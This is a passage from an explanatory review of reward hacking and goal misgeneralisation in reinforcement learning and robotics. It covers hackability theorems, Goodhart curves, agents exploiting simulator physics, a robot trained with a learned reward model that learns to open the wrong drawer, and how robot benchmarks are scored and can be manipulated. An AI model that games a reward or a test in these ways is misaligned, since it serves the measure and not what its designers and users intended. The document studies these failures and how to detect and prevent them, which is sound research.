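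It doesn't help to consider only policies with nearly the best proxy return, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because each group also fills a solid region.

The policies in a finite set are separate points, and there may be no point in the direction where the two rewards disagree. For any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, the paper proves that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant over the set nor a copy of the true ranking. However, the designer still has to find that proxy. Training can also change a neural network's action probabilities in very small steps, so it is probably closer to the case of a solid region.

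The definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never find that pair. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, although doing so would combine low proxy reward with high true reward. The theorems also assume finite numbers of states and actions. They rule out an unconditional guarantee for almost any proxy, but they don't show how often training goes wrong.

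### Why performance rises before it falls

A proxy often works well for a while. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the geometry of visit counts to explain why further training can then undo the improvement. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

Suppose a cleaning robot has eight hours a day to divide between a hall and a kitchen. An hour in the hall is worth 1 to the owner and an hour in the kitchen is worth 2, but the proxy reward swaps these values. The robot starts by spending one hour in each room and six hours idle.

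| Stage of training | Hours in hall | Hours in kitchen | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| No idle time left | 5 | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| End | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

Training first moves in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, adding two hours of cleaning in the hall for each hour in the kitchen. This is the wrong mixture, but the true reward also rises because the owner benefits from any extra cleaning. Once the robot has no idle time left, the proxy can rise only if the robot moves hours from the kitchen to the hall. Each hour moved adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true reward.

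A smaller error might do no harm. If an hour in the hall were worth 3 to the owner and an hour in the kitchen 2, the proxy would still get their relative value wrong. But moving hours to the hall would increase both the proxy and the owner's true reward, so training would end at the best outcome for the owner.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the error in a proxy by the angle between the directions in which the proxy and true rewards increase, which is about 37° in the table's example. If the angle is below 90° and training starts away from the edges, training always increases the true reward at first. Training changes direction each time it reaches a new edge, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the angle is smaller and more likely under greater optimisation pressure.

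The team looked for this pattern in small simulated environments, including grids of cells and randomly generated worlds. Its proxies were mixtures of the true reward and an unrelated random one. The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose at first and then fell. That percentage depends on the team's choice of proxies and environments, so it isn't an estimate for robots, but it shows that the pattern is neither rare nor inevitable.

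Stopping early can prevent the fall if the designer knows an upper limit on the angle. In the experiments, it prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Reward is lost because training has to stop as soon as any reward within that limit could start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

### When the fault is in the physics

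A correct reward can still lead to the wrong behaviour if the simulator is faulty. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 accounts of AI systems behaving unexpectedly, including several about physics. Most are new accounts from the researchers involved.

In one experiment, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. Agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box, "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter and get over the walls. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the outer wall, so the seekers couldn't use it. Both teams were pursuing the correct goal, but real boxes and walls don't behave this way.

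In another experiment, researchers searched for varied ways for a simulated humanoid robot to move, and measured how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Such experiments usually end an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low, which saves computing time and makes learning more stable. The researchers removed this rule to see what would happen. They had assumed that the robot couldn't move with its feet off the ground almost all the time, but it did so by falling over and sliding along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air. The search rewarded new behaviour, so this was arguably a success. It also showed that the rule had been helping to define what counted as walking.

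The same problem occurs on real hardware. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary algorithm connected transistors on a physical board to try to produce a circuit that oscillated steadily at 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio, using the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. It scored well because the scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and accepted anything that looked stable for that long.

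Dharna and colleagues class all three cases as weaknesses of the environment, though they acknowledge that the line between such weaknesses and faulty rewards is fuzzy. Letting agents push themselves along only while on the ground would stop the surfing. The circuit needed a longer test and better isolation.

A weak agent may never discover flaws like these. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt provided early evidence in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more effectively. They wrote imperfect proxies for several environments, and Skalse and colleagues report that training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases, the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A proxy that has been safe with one agent may therefore fail with a more capable one.

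### Opening the wrong drawer

When the true reward falls, a developer who measures it has a reason to stop. Luo, Xu and colleagues (not the HIL-SERL team) described a failure without that warning in *CriticHack* (October 2026). They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the score from Robometer, the reward model described earlier, as the reward. The robot's success rate rose, but it also became much more likely to open the wrong drawer.

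An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer started partly open, and a failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled that drawer out by more than another 20 mm. The team took the drawer positions directly from the simulator, so Robometer's mistakes couldn't affect the results. The policy had first learned from demonstrations, and each training run then gave it 5,040 practice attempts.

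For comparison, the reward in other runs was the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. The team then tested the policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
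| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's measure raised them by 13.9 and 1.6 points. The starting policy, task and training method were the same, so the difference came from the reward. Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs and all three RoboReward-8B runs.

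The results on the real robot are less precise because each row covers only 120 attempts. The rate of wrong-drawer failures differed by 14.2 percentage points between the Robometer policies and those trained on the simulator's measure, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The effect clearly carried over to the real cabinet, though its size is uncertain. The improvement in success from Robometer training was smaller there and may have been due to chance.

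Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how much a wrong drawer matters. If only success counts, the policy improved, though less than it could have. If a success is worth 1 and a wrong-drawer failure is worth −c, the average change in value per attempt in simulation was 0.102 − 0.109c, which is negative when c is more than about 0.94. On the real robot, the threshold was about 0.42. A person might accept the extra wrong-drawer failures if they only have to push the drawer back in, but not if their medicine is in the wrong drawer.

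### How both outcomes can grow

The explanation holds even if Robometer doesn't score the wrong drawer higher than the right one. It gave similar scores to successes and wrong-drawer failures, and far lower scores to the robot's other failures, most of which made little progress.

Suppose training maximises the average score minus a penalty, with strength 0.5, for moving away from the starting policy's behaviour. The best policy is found by multiplying the starting policy's probability of each attempt by e<sup>score/0.5</sup>, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. (This is the optimiser from the railway example, with k = 2.) The table shows the effect, using the real starting rates but assuming a single round-number score for each outcome.

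| Outcome | Starting share | Assumed score | Weight | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 0.70 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.52 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.02 | 46% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, while other failures become rarer. Under light optimisation pressure, an outcome becomes more common if its score is above the average for all attempts, which is 0.35 here. A wrong-drawer failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than a success. If it had scored 0.15 instead of 0.65, its share would have fallen to 10%, and the share of successes would have reached 36%.

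Robometer's real scores on the starting policy's attempts had the same pattern, averaging 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts. The team also trained a second starting policy with Robometer and compared its behaviour on the same simulated scenes before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes, 189 from other failures to wrong-drawer failures, and only 45 from successes to wrong-drawer failures.

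More pressure can correct the problem or make it much worse. In the calculation, the share of wrong-drawer failures peaks at about 34% when the penalty's strength falls to 0.14. The share then declines as the penalty weakens further, because successes score slightly higher. But real scores vary within each outcome, and strong pressure favours the highest-scoring attempts. In the study of the second starting policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures.

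In a simpler experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the policy, Luo and colleagues saw the loss of true reward that Goodhart's law predicts. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. In the main experiment, success had risen despite the same kind of scoring error because the optimization pressure was lower and there were still many other failures to replace.

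Stopping the main experiment earlier would have reduced both the harm and the benefit. For the second starting policy, success was up by 1.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7 after a quarter of training. By the end, success was up by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Every policy measured during training that succeeded more often also opened the wrong drawer more often.

### Why an accurate reward model missed it

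Robometer would have looked accurate in the checks a developer normally runs before training. A common measure is the **AUROC**, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 512 attempts by the starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850.

Those attempts included 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures. Comparing successes only with the other failures gives an AUROC of 0.914, while comparing them only with wrong-drawer failures gives 0.539, which is hardly better than guessing. The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

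(72 / 424) × 0.539 + (352 / 424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The difficult comparison had little influence on the overall AUROC because 83% of the failures were easy to recognise. The AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success.

The team also rescored stored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score for every outcome fell below 0.02, so Robometer responds to the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", the average score for successes at opening the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, while the average for attempts that opened the top drawer fell from 0.62 to 0.60. The score depends on whether the robot opens a drawer and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. The general-purpose models in RRM-Bench-1K had a similar weakness, rarely lowering their scores after a robot put an object in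 the wrong place.

### Predicting which mistakes will grow

If an outcome becomes more common when it scores better than the attempts it replaces, a developer can look for the problem before training. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy, labelling each attempt, and scoring all of them with the reward model. They then compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace, which in the drawer task means all attempts. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, while one training run needed 5,040.

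The test task required the robot to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube largely by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for stacking each cube. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether that cube was the target or the decoy.

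Before training, the team made a prediction for each of three arrangements:

- With the target in the first position and a nearly red decoy in the second, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55. The team predicted that decoy stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% of attempts to 69%.
- With the two cubes swapped, Robometer's preferred position held the target. The team predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.
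- With the target back in the first position, the decoy was nearly red in half of the attempts and blue in the other half. Robometer scored blue decoy stacks very low. The policy made one choice of position for both colours, and on average the scores favoured the target's position. The team again predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.

Success rose above 80% in the second and third arrangements. The same reward model, cubes and training method led to opposite results when the cubes changed places, so whether a reward model is safe depends on the policy and scene it will be used with.

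The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of the team's main studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and several share a starting policy, so the nine results are not all independent. Scores from the real robot's videos are also consistent with the check. Robometer scored the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures at 0.59 on average, versus 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts.

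The check can only find failures that someone has thought of and defined a label for. It also can't find behaviour that the starting policy never shows, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever weight multiplies it. Training the whole network can create new behaviour, as the team acknowledges, so passing the check does not rule out other exploits. The box-surfing seekers, for example, would probably have passed it at the start of their training.

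### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Once the check finds a problem, the reward has to change. Subtracting Robometer's score for one drawer from its score for the other doesn't work, because most wrong-drawer failures then rank above successes.

Using more labels does work. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled attempts and used its output as the reward for the second starting policy. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-drawer failures didn't increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added no measurable benefit once the classifier was available.

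The team's other repair needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program re-renders Robometer's eight video frames, leaving the robot and the object named in the instruction where they were but returning every other object to its starting position. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, the new frames show both drawers closed. Robometer then scores these frames with the original instruction.

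On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The new reward passed the check, and training on it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no decoy stacks. On the real robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original Robometer score. Their success rates were about the same.

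Two controls help explain why it worked. Rendering the frames again without moving any objects back still led to more wrong-object failures, so the improvement didn't come from the second rendering. The team also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. But the starting policy had nudged another drawer further than that in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts.

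The repair requires a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene, and a reliable list of the objects the instruction names. It also hides some kinds of damage. If a robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the program stands the glass up again before Robometer receives the frames, so the reward can't penalise the accident. A designer could add a separate penalty for damage, but the failure of the 1 mm rule suggests that the penalty would have to distinguish a broken glass from a nudged drawer.

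## How can we test whether a robot pursues the intended goal?

Luo and colleagues discovered that their robot was opening the wrong drawer because they had given that outcome its own label. A test that recorded only successes and failures would have shown a policy getting better. Testers therefore have to decide what to record besides success, and create situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour. (RRM-Bench-1K, described earlier, tests the models that judge robots, not the robots' own policies.)

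### Scoring an attempt

The simplest method scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and the result depends on the tolerance the tester chooses. Suppose a robot places a mug ten times and misses its target by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.2, 2.6, 3.5, 4, 6, 9 and 14 cm. Its success rate is 50% with a tolerance of 3 cm and 90% with one of 10 cm. Both tolerances come from the published criteria described earlier.

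A time limit is also a threshold. Arkhangelskiy (2026) writes in *PhAIL* that real-robot tests still measure success at a fixed time limit, with 25 or fewer attempts per condition. He proposes plotting the share of attempts that have succeeded at each point in time. If one robot has succeeded in 60% of its attempts after 30 seconds and 95% after two minutes, while another has succeeded in 80% and 85%, which robot is better depends on how long the user will wait.

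Graded scores give credit for unfinished work. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides each attempt into stages worth ten points in total. For opening a drawer, the robot earns 2 points for reaching it, 3 for turning the gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for moving the arm back. An attempt can succeed without the last stage, and each retry lowers the score by half a point. Two of the policies tested scored 50 out of 100 over ten attempts at this task without ever succeeding. Reaching the drawer and turning the gripper every time would also give that score. Another policy scored 60 on a task that involved putting three books in their places on a shelf, again with no successes.

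Graded scores can rise as success rates fall. On RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, the leading system succeeded in 86.8% of attempts at simple tasks and 79.1% at complex ones, but its average progress score was higher on the complex tasks, at 95.1 compared with 93.3. The complex tasks have more parts, so missing one part probably lowers the score less.

Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* for household tasks ranks policies by the fraction of sub-goals they complete, on the grounds that this compares them more reliably than a pass-or-fail result. That is a good reason when most policies fail most tasks, but someone who wants the laundry done also needs to know how often a policy completes the whole task. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 as the controller of a simulated humanoid in November 2026, but completed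 only 61 of its 100 attempts. No model got any item into the washing machine. In a separate experiment, seven models broke a dish at least once after being told that it was fragile. A rubric that scores only where the dish ends up would not record the damage.

Human comparisons can capture qualities that a rubric omits. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) found that people regularly gave two attempts the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because the robot moved more swiftly or confidently. However, a preference doesn't show whether either attempt was acceptable.

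### What twenty trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. Its true success rate could differ considerably from 90%, and a 95% **confidence interval** gives a range of plausible values. The textbook formula for this range is

0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20)

which runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by including every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. If p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96, its limits are

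[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or about 70% to 97%. The robot might therefore fail anywhere from 3% to 30% of the time.

Extra trials narrow the interval slowly. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives a similar interval for an observed rate of 90%. It runs from 80.5% to 95.9% with 70 trials and from 88.0% to 91.8% with 1,030, so about fifteen times as many trials make it about a quarter as wide.

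Comparing two robots takes even more trials. If one robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and the other in 14 of 20, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to 44. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 90% and 80%, a tester needs about 200 trials of each robot.

Testing both robots from the same starting positions can help, as long as the testers publish the result from each position. Suppose robot A succeeds from 90 of 100 positions and robot B from 93. If B succeeds everywhere A does and from three more positions, the difference just passes a common test of statistical significance. But the averages would be the same if B succeeded from all ten positions where A fails and failed from seven where A succeeds, and the difference would then fall far short of significance.

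Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, applied this reasoning to papers that claimed a new record. On LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, the published averages were enough to prove a significant improvement in only 19.8% of cases. On the newer RoboTwin 2.0, the figure was 73.7%, partly because that benchmark has fewer entries and larger gaps between them. Many of the other improvements may be real, but the averages alone can't show that they are.

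Confidence intervals also assume that conditions stay the same from trial to trial. Yakefu and colleagues say that the measured success rate for one model and task can vary from 0% to 100% between tests. They compared tests run by people who had collected the training data, people new to the task, and the model's developers. The developers got better results by gradually moving the objects towards positions where the robot tended to succeed. To prevent this, RoboChallenge shows the tester a reference photograph laid over the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match.

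### Fixed tasks or free choice

RoboChallenge and RoboArena both test general-purpose policies on real robots, but they control different parts of the test.

| | RoboChallenge | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 30 fixed tabletop tasks | Evaluators choose tasks and scenes |
| Robots | Ten machines of four types | One type of robot arm, at seven universities |
| First published study | Ten attempts per task, or 300 per policy | 612 comparisons, and 4,284 attempts in all |
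| Main result | Success rate and stage points | Ranking from people's preferences |

In a RoboArena session, a server picks two policies at random without telling the evaluator which they are. The evaluator sets up a scene, writes an instruction, runs both policies from closely matched starting positions and records which did better. A version of the Bradley–Terry model then ranks the policies from these comparisons. It accounts for task difficulty, because a task that is trivial for both policies gives little evidence of which is better.

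To check RoboArena's method, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators run all seven policies on every task and ranked the policies by average progress. RoboArena's ranking from paired comparisons matched this fuller ranking better than a conventional test with 17 tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This is good evidence for using varied tasks, but RoboArena had an advantage because the fuller ranking came from the same scenes and evaluators as its comparisons.

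In RoboChallenge's first results, the best policy was Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which succeeded in about 43% of attempts when trained separately for each task. When trained on a mixture of tasks, with about 50 examples of each, it succeeded in about 18%. Spirit AI's Spirit v1.5 had reached 50.33% by January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). With 300 attempts per policy, its lead of about eight percentage points over π0.5 is close to what chance could produce.

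RoboArena's ranking changed quickly in June 2026. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* lists Spirit v1.6 at 1,924, ahead of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy at 1,881 and DreamZero at 1,763. On the usual Elo scale, a 43-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons, and a 161-point lead about 72%.

Later that month, Pertsch (2026) said in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had found some evidence of manipulation and taken steps to protect the benchmark. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that some teams, which it doesn't name, had volunteered as evaluators but often left assigned evaluations unfinished. Hiding the policies' names offers little protection if an evaluator can recognise a policy by its movements and abandon a session that is going badly.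 The leaderboard now marks policies with few evaluations, and Spirit's place near the top carried low confidence because it had so few.

The benchmark *RoboDojo* (2026) gives each policy 180 real-world attempts and has human experts perform the tasks by operating the same kind of robot. If the experts fail too, the hardware may be the problem. Another benchmark, *RoboColosseum* (2026), tests eight AI systems across four types of robot and reports results separately with and without extra training for the task.

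### What simulation predicts about real robots

Simulation makes it practical to run enough trials to narrow the confidence intervals. The leading system on RoboLab had 3,000 attempts, ten times as many as a policy gets in RoboChallenge. NVIDIA says that RoboLab's rankings "correlate strongly" with RoboArena's, though the leaderboard doesn't include a coefficient. Some of the scores support the claim. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy (36.8%) ranks above DreamZero (25.7%) on RoboLab, as it did on RoboArena in June. π0-FAST (15.5%) also ranks above π0 (5.0%) and a simpler policy (3.4%), matching the pattern Atreya and colleagues found on real robots.

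A correlation of 1 between simulated and real success rates means that the points lie on a rising straight line, which can happen even when the simulator gets every rate wrong. The drawer experiments give three pairs of rates, for the starting policy, the policies trained on Robometer and those trained on the simulator's own measure. Their correlation is above 0.999, but the simulator overstated the real rate by more than half each time. Three points are too few to expect such a close fit elsewhere, but they show why a simulator that ranks policies correctly may still be a poor guide to how often a robot will fail in someone's kitchen.

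Even when the overall correlation is strong, the ranking of policies of similar quality can also be wrong. Across all RoboLab tasks, π0.5 does slightly better than DreamZero, but on complex tasks DreamZero succeeds in 24 of 170 attempts and π0.5 in 23 of 170. A real-world test of ordinary size could not determine which policy is better when the difference is this small.

Simulation also lets the tester change one thing while keeping everything else the same. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, 2026) varies textures and object positions in this way. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that RoboArena's free choice of scenes makes such controlled changes difficult.

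### One reward, two goals

Suppose that in every training kitchen the shelf is to the left of the sink. A robot that puts the mug on the shelf earns the full reward, and so does one that puts it on whatever stands to the left of the sink. If R₁ rewards the first goal and R₂ the second, then

R₁(s) = R₂(s) for every state s that the robot reaches in training

Training on either reward, with the same random choices, would produce exactly the same network. The correct reward therefore can't determine which goal the robot will follow in a kitchen with the shelf on the right, so goal misgeneralisation can arise without any error in the specification.

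In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, ignoring the coin.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) explains why a network might settle on the wrong goal. Many rules fit any finite set of training data, and neural networks tend to favour simple ones. In the paper's example, an image classifier that has learned to recognise insects by the leaves behind them can fail when an insect appears on an unusual background. Likewise, "left of the sink" may be easier for a robot to learn than the shape of a shelf.

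More training in the same kitchens won't help, and adding a few different kitchens may not help much. If the shelf is on the right in one out of 1,000 training attempts, a robot that always goes left loses at most 0.1% of its reward.

Maier and colleagues argue that training almost never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. A network may be too small to represent the best policy, training may stop before finding it, and the training data never match the world exactly. This is true, but it doesn't by itself show that the network has a different goal. A robot that drops one mug in a hundred falls short of the best policy but may still be trying to put mugs on the shelf.

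### Moving blocks and reversing instructions

Many robot benchmarks can't distinguish following an instruction from recognising which task comes next. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of about 90 million parameters that can't process language and instead receives a numbered code for each task. They compared it with OpenVLA, a well-known vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, and with the best published results on LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

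| LIBERO task group | Network that can't read | OpenVLA | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

The team trained the small network separately for each group and reported the best of several saved versions, which gave it some advantage. A policy with a high score may still understand its instructions, but the score doesn't prove it. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO.

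Two variants of the LIBERO benchmark, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, change the scenes and instructions, and policies that scored high on the original score lower on them. Jiang and colleagues object that these changes go beyond anything in the training data, so a lower score may only show that the policy performs poorly in unfamiliar scenes. Their own tests stay within the range of the training data.

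On the CALVIN benchmark, a policy receives chains of five instructions, and its score is the average number it completes. The coloured blocks start in varied positions during training but in fixed positions in the official test. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range, X-VLA's score fell from 4.17 to 3.14, and the scores of two older models fell by 0.75 and 0.50. Drawing new chains of instructions with the official program changed the scores by at most 0.11, so the policies seem to have adapted to the fixed block positions.

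The team also changed a task in SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, where the robot has to stack a green block on a yellow one. One version reversed the instruction to yellow on green. In another, the target block started on a third block instead of on the table. The two weaker policies did worst with the reversed instruction. The two stronger ones handled it, but their success fell sharply when the block was raised.

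### Clumsy, mistaken or after something else?

A fall in the success rate doesn't reveal what the robot was trying to do. Suppose two robots each get 100 attempts at the reversed instruction, with these results:

| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow on green, as asked | 20 | 20 |
| Green on yellow, as in the original task | 70 | 5 |
| Dropped, missed or unfinished | 10 | 75 |

Both robots succeed 20% of the time. Robot A stacks blocks skilfully but ignores the new instruction, while Robot B usually can't stack them. More practice at grasping might help B, but it would probably make A better at building the wrong stack.

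In a control test, the tester moves the blocks but keeps the original instruction, so both goals still lead to the same stack. If the robot succeeds in this test but builds the wrong stack when the instruction changes, clumsiness isn't a good explanation for the error.

The stronger SimplerEnv policies suggest that a robot could also fail while pursuing the right goal, because it misjudges an object's position. Jiang and colleagues point out that a single fixed camera makes a block's height hard to judge, so a policy may act as if every block sits on the table. The robot could then reach too low for a raised block.

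A robot that lacks memory can also appear to pursue the wrong goal. RoboChallenge includes tasks in which the same image can appear at different stages, such as pressing three buttons in order. Policies averaged 5% success on these tasks, compared with 22% overall. They received only the current image, so they had no record of which buttons they had already pressed. If a robot presses the pink button twice for this reason, adding memory would help more than improving its reward.

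Testers should also check how the training reward would score the wrong outcome. In the CriticHack experiments, the reward was at fault because the learned reward model gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer. The CoinRun reward was not at fault, since an agent would have received no reward for running past the coin.

### Does a reward state a goal at all?

Calling any of this the "wrong goal" assumes that a trained policy has a goal and that the reward was meant to supply it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who once treated reward functions as specifying goals, now calls that a misconception. In the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, each action changes the network by

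change in weights = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

The reward sets the size of the change to the policy, and also the sign of the change if rewards can be negative. Turner compares it to a separate learning rate for each piece of experience. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, and after training there may be no reward. A robot rewarded for shelving mugs becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. It may then respond to mugs, to shelves or to the left side of the sink, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward.

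*Chess bots do not have goals*, an online essay, argues that "trying to win" predicts a chess program's moves very well, but only within the rules of the game. The program doesn't protest at an illegal move, set traps suited to a weak opponent or look for more games to win. Many different goals would produce the same legal moves, and according to the essay, training on chess gives the program no reason to acquire one of the few that would look like a desire to win in the wider world.

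An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose introduction to AI risk had used chess as an example, replied that the example was meant only to show that a program can pursue one goal through a long series of moves. In the employee's view, chess programs are safe because they can do so little. Someone could list every possible output in advance and check that none is dangerous, which nobody can do for a general-purpose system.

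The essay and the reply disagree partly because they use the word "goal" differently. In the essay, a goal is a simple description that predicts a system's behaviour everywhere, and "winning" doesn't predict what a chess program would do outside the board. The reply requires only a description that works in the system's own domain. A robot that reliably shelves mugs in its training kitchens has a goal by the reply's standard, but finding out whether it meets the essay's standard requires tests in changed conditions, such as moving the shelf. The chess program's lack of illegal moves is weak evidence either way, because it can only choose legal ones. A robot arm has more options, such as blocking a camera, so tests of its behaviour outside the task can be more informative.

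There is still a good case for treating reward as the objective. Maier and colleagues note that the standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximise total reward. They reject this as a description of real systems, but accept that the objective would completely determine the behaviour if training perfectly matched the world, the network were large enough and computing power were unlimited. Reward hacking also suggests that the reward can be a better guide to behaviour than the designer's intentions, since anyone trying to predict that the bicycle would ride in circles had to look at its reward.

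Some robots also keep using a reward after training. Tian and colleagues describe systems in which a policy proposes several actions, a reward model scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. Turner's point about training applies less to these systems, because the robot selects each action directly by its score. If the reward model doesn't account for the glasses in front of the shelf, the robot can choose a path through them even if the underlying policy learned to avoid them.

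For a policy that works without such a scorer, an experiment could look for signs of reward-seeking, but the result would be hard to interpret. Suppose a lamp lights up during training whenever the robot earns reward, and the testers later connect the lamp to a button. A robot that leaves the mug and presses the button has learned something other than shelving mugs. It may have learned to seek reward or only to seek light, and it would be hard to tell which because both earned the same reward in training.

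## Which methods make a goal robust to errors in its specification?

Tests can reveal a wrong goal only after training has produced it, and only in situations that someone thought to set up. A developer who finds a particular fault can fix it, for example by re-rendering each attempt so that only the named object has moved, or by giving the reward model more examples of real failures. More general methods assume that the reward is wrong somewhere, without knowing where. They treat the reward as evidence about the goal, correct it with feedback, limit how far a policy goes in pursuing it, limit the policy's side effects, or screen the experience the policy learns from. These methods work without the true reward, but each requires something else in its place, often a **base policy**, which is an existing way of behaving that is at least tolerable.

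### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced **inverse reward design** in 2017 with the example of a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The robot's designer doesn't anticipate lava, so the reward doesn't account for it. When the robot later encounters lava, it takes the reward literally, gives lava an arbitrary value such as zero, and drives across.

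Inverse reward design treats the written reward as the designer's choice for a particular set of environments. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e<sup>βJ<sub>true</sub>(π)</sup>

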